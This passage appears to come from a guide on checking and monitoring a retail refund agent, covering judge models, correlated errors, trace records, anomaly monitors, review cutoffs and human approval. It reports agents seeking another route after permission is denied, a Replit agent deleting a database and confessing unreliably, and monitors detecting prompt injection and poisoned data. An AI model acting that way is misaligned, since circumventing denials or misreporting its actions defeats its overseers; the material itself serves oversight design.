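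### When a second model helps

A program can't easily check whether the agent overlooked an item in a long complaint, so the retailer could have a second model read the complaint and judge the agent's decision.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this arrangement with 37 openly available models and nine sets of questions. One model solved each problem and another judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers measured the benefit as

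*verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct*

This is the improvement the system would get if the first model kept trying until the second accepted a solution. In tests with 144 pairs of models, the formula predicted the improvement well when the first model had up to ten attempts. For the agents in the terminal study, the gain would be 51.5 − 31.9 ≈ 20 points. With the same checks, an agent that was already right 90% of the time could gain only about 5 points.

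Models gained most from judging solutions by a different family of models, less from judging those by another model in their own family, and least from judging their own. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

Additional training in reasoning made the Qwen models better at judging answers from other model families, but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from an extra self-check because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but in 1–2% from two older families.

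Judging helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking a solution, such as a completed sudoku, can be much easier than finding it. It helped less with factual questions, because a model that lacks the relevant fact cannot recognise the right answer either. In the refund system, a second model could probably find an arithmetic error, but it could not detect that the retailer had changed its policy unless someone supplied the new one.

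The models in this study only read and judged written solutions. An agent that runs tests on its own work gets new evidence, so it may gain much more from self-verification than these models did.

### Do judge models favour their own work?

Developers often worry about self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to score its own work too highly. Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that scores its own answers higher may simply have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing each score with a reference judgement of the answer's quality.

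A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it cannot identify the right one, and it might have chosen the same answer if another model had written it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this and found that only 51% of the examples in earlier work remained statistically significant.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed another clue to authorship, writing style, by having ten models choose sets of rules for a story from a shared list and then judge one another's choices. When the judges did not know which model had made each choice, they showed no preference for their own. With labels added, they scored choices labelled as their own higher and those labelled as another model's lower, even when the labels were false.

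Hiding the author's name may not stop a judge from favouring its own work, because it can sometimes recognise ordinary text or code as its own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges scored answers against a list of specific criteria. The bias was stronger for answers that the judge identified as its own, especially in programming.

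The retailer should therefore leave the agent's name out of what the judge sees. Like a human reviewer, the judge should see the customer's message and the actual tool calls instead of the agent's description of them.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Having a different model check the work removes the most direct form of self-preference, but the two models can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

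Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A judge that shares an agent's error would have given the same wrong answer, so it marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A weak judge may therefore reject good decisions by a stronger refund agent.

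Adding more judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much statistical information as this many independent judges:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

The effective number falls from *n* when the judges' errors are uncorrelated to 1 when they are perfectly correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) built ten judges from five small models, each with two different instructions. The judges chose the better of two answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the formula gives an effective number of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, fewer than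 one such item would have been expected.

The strongest models in the study by Hossain and colleagues shared even more errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right about 92% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A majority vote of the three would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. It was actually right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single judge.

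Combining strong and weak models reduced the correlation between errors, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. Six strong models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. But the larger panel did not always make better decisions. On the first test it was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong models. On a second test, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the larger panel was right 71.3% of the time and the three strong models 68.0%. The effective number of judges measures how much their errors overlap but doesn't measure how accurate each judge is.

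Even a different kind of judge may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper and faster judges called decision models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to think harder. Some of these errors may have been cases where the human raters disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

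Shared errors can also distort comparisons between two versions of an agent. If ten judges each score the same 100 refunds, their 1,000 votes are not independent results. In up to 28% of the comparisons made by Hossain and colleagues, a difference between two sets of answers looked statistically significant when every vote was treated as independent, but not when the votes were analyzed by item. The retailer should combine the votes on each refund and count each refund once.

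Before paying for a second judge, the retailer can test both judges on refunds that a clerk has already checked. Suppose each judge misses 30 of 100 known errors. If their mistakes were independent, about nine errors would get past both. If 25 actually get past both, the second judge catches only five errors the first one missed, and it may add false alarms. A program that looks up the current policy might catch more of the remaining 25, because it would use information that neither judge has.

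## Monitoring live runs and deciding when to stop or ask a person

A refund can pass every check and still be wrong, and some failures show up only when someone compares many refunds. A monitor is a rule, statistic or model that inspects runs while the system is in use and raises alarms. After an alarm, the retailer can let the agent continue, stop it, or escalate, which means stopping the action and passing the decision to a person.

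### What a trace has to record

A monitor can use only what the trace contains. Suppose a customer complains in March that the agent refunded €60 for her €80 headphones in January. To find out why, the retailer needs to know which model handled the case, what document the model received before each action, which inputs it gave each tool, what each tool returned and who approved the payment. The retailer also needs the January version of the policy, because the page may have changed since.

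OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software records, has conventions for recording agent runs. Software writes a "span", a record with labelled fields, for each operation. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers whole agents. OpenTelemetry also has fields for the results of later evaluations.

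| To establish | The trace needs | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Which system acted | Versions of the agent and the model | Included when available |
| What the model received | Instructions, messages and retrieved text | Optional, off by default |
| What the agent did | Each tool's name and inputs | Name recommended, inputs optional |
| What came back | Each tool's result or error | Error type required after an error, result optional |
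| Who allowed it | The approver, or the rule that made approval unnecessary | No field for agents or tools |
| Whether it was right | The result of a later check | A score and a label such as "pass" |

With the default settings, the records of a correct €80 refund and a mistaken €160 refund could differ only in their times and identifiers. Both would show a call to the payment tool that ended without an error.

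The defaults leave out the content because it is large and often sensitive. For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span, so that a company can restrict who reads the content. Companies often keep only a sample of their spans to save money, but a 1% sample of 10,000 refunds would probably contain none of the seven wrong payments. Under the conventions, developers who upload content separately should therefore do so for every call, even if the span is not kept. The retailer has to add its own fields for approvals, including what the reviewer saw. OpenTelemetry still marks the conventions as in development, so the fields may change.

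### One run, many runs and the whole system

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, divide monitors into three scopes.

| Scope | What the monitor compares | In the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Within a run | Items in one run with each other or with a rule | The refund with the order total |
| Across runs | One run with the others | A payment ten times the usual size |
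| Structural | What should pass between the parts with what does | Closed cases with completed bank transfers |

The structural monitor in the table would detect the refund that a customer's bank rejected a day later, but no check inside the run could.

To decide what is unusual, a monitor can use a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. For one item in a run,

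*z = (value − average of the run's items) / standard deviation of the run's items*

Boston and colleagues usually raise an alarm when the score passes 2, or 3 for processing times, where a few very slow cases are normal. They ignore differences in the harmless direction, such as unusually high quality. If values followed a bell curve, about 2.3% would pass 2 in the harmful direction.

The rule works badly in small groups, because an extreme value also raises the average and the standard deviation. Suppose nine runs refund €76, €77 and so on up to €84, and a tenth pays €800. The ten payments average €152 with a standard deviation of €228, so the €800 scores only 2.85. No value in a group of ten can score above 2.85, however large, so a threshold of 3 would never raise an alarm. Boston and colleagues list one monitor with this threshold for runs of about ten documents, and none of their findings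 came from it.

For comparisons across runs, they use a leave-one-out version, which compares each run with all the others:

*z = (value for this run − average of the other runs) / standard deviation of the other runs*

The other nine payments have an average of €80 and a standard deviation of €2.74, so the €800 now scores about 263.

### Planted errors that no monitor noticed

Boston and colleagues tested their monitors on an early agent system for auditors, which was supposed to find inconsistencies between documents such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. They generated documents for 120 fictional companies. For 100 companies, the system processed both a clean set of ten documents and a set with one planted error, such as a wrong total or dates in an impossible order. For the other 20, it processed only a clean set, for a total of 220 runs.

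The system had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the step meant to compare documents received nothing to compare them with. That step still reported "pass" every time, and the system never reported an error in any document.

The monitors did no better. Boston and colleagues had expected the monitors' output to vary more when a run contained an error, but the alarms on clean runs and on runs with planted errors were indistinguishable. They conclude that the system's defects hid the errors, since reading every document as an invoice set off about 46 alarms per run regardless of what the documents contained. The monitors might also have missed the errors in a working system, because they measured things like processing time and the number of fields filled in, which a wrong total need not affect. Repeating the test on a repaired system would distinguish between the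 two explanations, but Boston and colleagues did not do this.

They also tested a method that gives each finding one of the four severity levels from MIL-STD-882E and sends the critical ones to people.

| Scope | Findings | To automated tracking | To people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a run | 10,136 | 10,136 | 0 |
| Across runs | 97 | 74 | 23 |
| Structural | 220 | 0 | 220 |
| Total | 10,453 | 10,210 | 243 |

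This reduced the number of findings for people to review by a factor of 43. But every finding kept the severity suggested for its monitor before the test began, so the split reflects which monitor raised the alarm, not how serious the problem was. The 220 structural findings were also false, because the test software had counted hidden Mac files as missing documents. The planted errors had no visible effect on the alarms, so there is no evidence that reviewing the remaining 23 findings would have uncovered any of those errors.

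The study covers one early system, one audit procedure and artificial documents. Four of its five authors work at Reins AI, a company whose business is making agents reliable. They recommend monitoring a system from the start because the first problems that monitoring reveals are the most important to fix. The test gives this some support, since the many identical alarms pointed to the invoice defect, although the researchers already knew about that defect.

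The retailer can learn more from the null result. Before relying on a dashboard that shows no alarms, it should see whether the deliberately wrong refunds it uses to test its other checks also trigger one.

### Learning what a normal run looks like

In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) had more success with monitors that learn from normal runs. They simulated over 2,000 normal runs of each application they studied and trained small neural networks to compress and rebuild the records. The networks rebuild familiar kinds of runs accurately and unfamiliar kinds badly, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt records raises an alarm. One network used measurements such as running time and the number of tool calls, a second used the text the agents wrote, and a third combined both.

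The table shows how the combined version did on test sets of 200 runs, half of which contained a failure.

| Failure | Failures caught | Normal runs that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's input | 84% | 24% |
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% |
| False information planted in the agent's data | 61% | 65% |

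The web page attack was the easiest to detect because it sent the agent from link to link, which made the runs obviously unusual. Planted data did not disrupt the run, and the combined monitor raised more alarms on normal runs than on affected ones. The text-only version did better, catching 71% of affected runs with false alarms on 28% of normal ones. An out-of-date policy page would probably be as hard to detect as planted data, because the agent would still go through its usual six steps and write its usual polite email.

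The monitor took about 0.06 seconds per decision, compared with more than eight for the fastest method based on a large language model, so the retailer could run such a monitor on every refund. But the retailer would have to train it on its own system and retrain it after some changes. Solomon and colleagues found that replacing a tool made retraining necessary, while rewording a task to say something similar usually did not.

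### Why most alarms are false

Half of the runs in those tests were failures. In live use failures are much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are right is

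*90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%*

Catching every harmful action would raise this only to 9%. Reducing false alarms makes far more difference.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

On average, the combined monitor in LumiMAS caught 77% of failures and raised an alarm on 27% of normal runs. If 1 run in 1,000 failed, only about 1 alarm in 350 would come from a failed run. Solomon and colleagues added a language model that reads each suspicious run and can dismiss the alarm, which cut false alarms by about 60%. Even if the model never dismissed a real failure, only about 1 alarm in 140 would then come from a failed run.

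A second stage can still be worthwhile if the first is good enough. Suppose a slower check examines the 1,089 alarms in the first example and confirms 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so 62% of the remaining alarms are real, but the check has dismissed nine real alarms. This calculation assumes that the second check is as accurate on these alarms as on other actions, which is unlikely if both stages tend to flag the same unusual but harmless refunds.

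### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it if the supplier makes it available. If the refund agent writes "no order matches this name, so I will use the closest one", a monitor could stop the run before the agent sends any money, even though the tool call alone might look normal.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show how it arrived at an action, just as the Replit agent's confession was unreliable evidence of what caused the deletion. A worrying sentence in the reasoning is a good reason to look more closely, but checks are still needed when the reasoning is reassuring. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its models' written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

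### When a review is worth its cost

The retailer can work out when to ask a person from three quantities. Let *c* be the calibrated chance that the agent's decision is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *R* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is (1 − *c*) × *L*. If a review always finds the error, the retailer pays *R* instead. It should therefore ask when

*(1 − c) × L > R*

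which is the same as

*c < 1 − R / L*

If a wrong decision costs €200 and a review costs €5, the confidence cutoff is 1 − 5/200 = 97.5%. The retailer should send any decision below 97.5% to a clerk and let the rest through. A €5 review is never worthwhile for an email that would cost €2 if badly worded.

The 1,000 refunds that the clerk checked earlier fell into groups that were 99%, 95% and 90% correct. If each failure costs €200, the retailer should review the 95% and 90% groups. Reviewing those 200 refunds would cost €1,000 and prevent 12 failures, which would save €2,400. Reviewing the other 800 would cost €4,000 and prevent eight failures, which would save €1,600.

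The same rule can be used to decide which alarms to review. An alarm that is right 8% of the time has an expected value of about €16.50, so it is worth a €5 review even though most such alarms are false. If the alarm is right only once in 350 times, its expected value is €0.57, which is less than the review costs.

Reviewers miss errors too. If a clerk catches a share *q* of wrong decisions, the rule becomes

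*(1 − c) × q × L > R*

With *q* = 0.6, the cutoff falls from 97.5% to 95.8%, because each review prevents less harm. A retailer with careless reviewers should ask them less often and put more effort into other safeguards.

The rule is based on expected loss, so it gives no extra weight to ruinous outcomes. The retailer should therefore keep fixed limits for them, such as requiring approval for all refunds above €500, however confident the agent is. If a request is unclear, the agent should ask the customer what she meant, because the clerk doesn't know either.

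### Setting the cutoff from checked runs

The formula needs a calibrated *c*, but a retailer can instead use runs with known results to choose a cutoff on the agent's raw ratings. This approach, called selective prediction, lets the agent act alone only when its rating is above the cutoff and leaves other decisions to someone else. The retailer sorts its checked refunds by rating and looks for the lowest cutoff that keeps failures among the automatic refunds below a target.

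Suppose the target is 1%. In the earlier sample, the 800 refunds rated 95% or more had eight failures, which is 1%. But eight failures in 800 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, so the retailer would need a higher cutoff or more checked refunds to be confident of meeting the target. If it tries many cutoffs and keeps the one that looks best, it should test that cutoff on new refunds, because some of the apparent success will be luck.

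Conformal prediction gives a formal guarantee. To catch at least 90% of failures, the retailer takes *n* refunds known to have failed and sorts them from the lowest rating to the highest. It sets the cutoff at the rating in position

*k = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up*

and sends every refund rated at or below the cutoff to a person. With 20 known failures, *k* = 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19, so the cutoff is the second-highest rating among them. A new failure is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls at or below the cutoff is therefore at least 19/21, or about 90.5%.

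The guarantee holds even if the ratings are nearly useless, but the retailer then has to review more refunds. Eight of the 20 failures had ratings of 95% or more, so the cutoff would be in the top group, and the clerk might have to check most of the 1,000 refunds.

Both methods assume that new refunds resemble the checked ones. If a new model, a changed policy or a wave of fraud breaks that assumption, the guarantee no longer holds. The same score can also mean different things for different models. Matsnev tried three cutoffs for when an agent should ask for clarification on household tasks. At the strictest, 0.75, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp detected 98% of incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 detected 4%. At 0.25, GPT-5.1 detected 62%.

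To detect such changes, the retailer should have the clerk check a random sample of the automatic refunds as well as the low-rated ones. Otherwise it will never learn of silent failures that received high ratings. Changes take longer to detect with small samples. If the failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a sample of 300 would contain about six failures instead of three, but a sample that size would contain six or more about one time in twelve even if the rate were still 1%.

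### The person who approves

These rules only work if the reviewer reads what the agent proposes. People who see many similar requests tend to stop reading them (approval fatigue). They may also trust the agent's suggestion over their own judgement (automation bias).

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request left out information users needed. For example, it might show a routine command to run a setup script but not what the script would do. Incident reports show how approvals fail but not how often, because people don't report approvals that go well.

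Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping reviews under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than trust. If the retailer sets cutoffs using a clerk's past approvals as labels, it may count errors as successes.

Sending a reviewer more requests can even make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who has already approved hundreds of harmless ones and lets a malicious action through. Suppose, using invented rates, that a clerk catches 90% of the failures in a queue of 200 refunds but only 40% in a queue of 1,000. The 200 lowest-rated refunds in the earlier sample contained 12 failures, of which the clerk would catch about 11. If the retailer sent all 1,000 refunds, the clerk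 would catch eight of the 20 failures.

Asking people less often does not solve the problem by itself, though. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) let people write rules in advance about what an agent could do, including when it should ask them. These participants got fewer requests about actions that went beyond the task than people using the other two designs, but approved more of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 and the rules had allowed 15.

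*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve agents' actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. This could be sensible when someone is working alongside an agent, but it would help less with refunds, where the clerk sees only the cases that the system sends. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also warns that people often cannot keep up when watching an agent in real time.

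The content of the request matters as much as the number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, a €450 refund looks acceptable until the clerk learns that the agent has already paid €450 on the same order. The request should therefore include the total refunded so far, the customer's own message, and whether anyone can still cancel the payment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends marking how reversible an action is and letting the reviewer change its details as well as approve or reject it. The clerk could then correct €160 to €80 without starting again.

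The retailer can measure its reviewers the same way it measures its software. Over a month, it could slip 20 deliberately wrong refunds into the clerk's queue and block them from being paid. If the clerk catches 12, *q* is about 0.6. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, but that is better than assuming the clerk catches everything.

### Retrying, undoing, stopping and restricting

Some problems need a faster response than a person can give, and others don't need a person. If a read from the order database fails, the agent can try again, because reading an order twice does no harm. Retrying a payment is safe only if the second attempt reuses the first one's reference number, so that the payment service can reject a duplicate. Retrying does little to correct an error in the model's judgement, because agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on the same task.

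Undoing an action works only if someone has prepared for it. Replit could restore the deleted database because the platform kept earlier versions. The retailer's payment service sends refunds at night, so a monitor that runs every evening could cancel a suspicious one before the money leaves. Once a stranger has received the money, the retailer can only ask for it back. A delay before an irreversible step can therefore be more useful than a faster monitor, as long as valid refunds still arrive by the promised date.

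Stopping a run also needs planning, because a half-finished task can do harm. Before the fifth step, the retailer can stop a refund without moving any money. Between the fifth and sixth, the customer has her refund but no notice, so she may write again and receive a second refund. When a run stops, ordinary software should record which steps are complete, keep new runs from paying on the same order, and pass the case to a person. The stop should block the agent's access to the payment service instead of relying on an instruction to the agent.

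The system also needs a rule for when nobody responds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent pause. For refunds, the case should go to a second clerk after a set time, because an unanswered request can leave a valid claim unpaid.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to do the task after a person denies permission. This is useful if the person objected only to the method. But if the clerk rejects a refund because the claim is false, the agent might send a voucher for the same amount. The clerk therefore needs one option to reject only that payment and another to close the claim and have software block every form of compensation for it.

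When an alarm concerns the whole system, the retailer can reduce the agent's permissions instead of shutting it down. If a sentinel case fails because of an old policy page, the agent could keep reading requests and drafting decisions while the payment service blocks its refunds. Staff would approve each refund until someone had corrected the page and the sentinel case passed again. The retailer could then restore automatic payment in stages, perhaps starting with refunds below €50, and check a larger random sample than usual until it had enough results to set a new cutoff.
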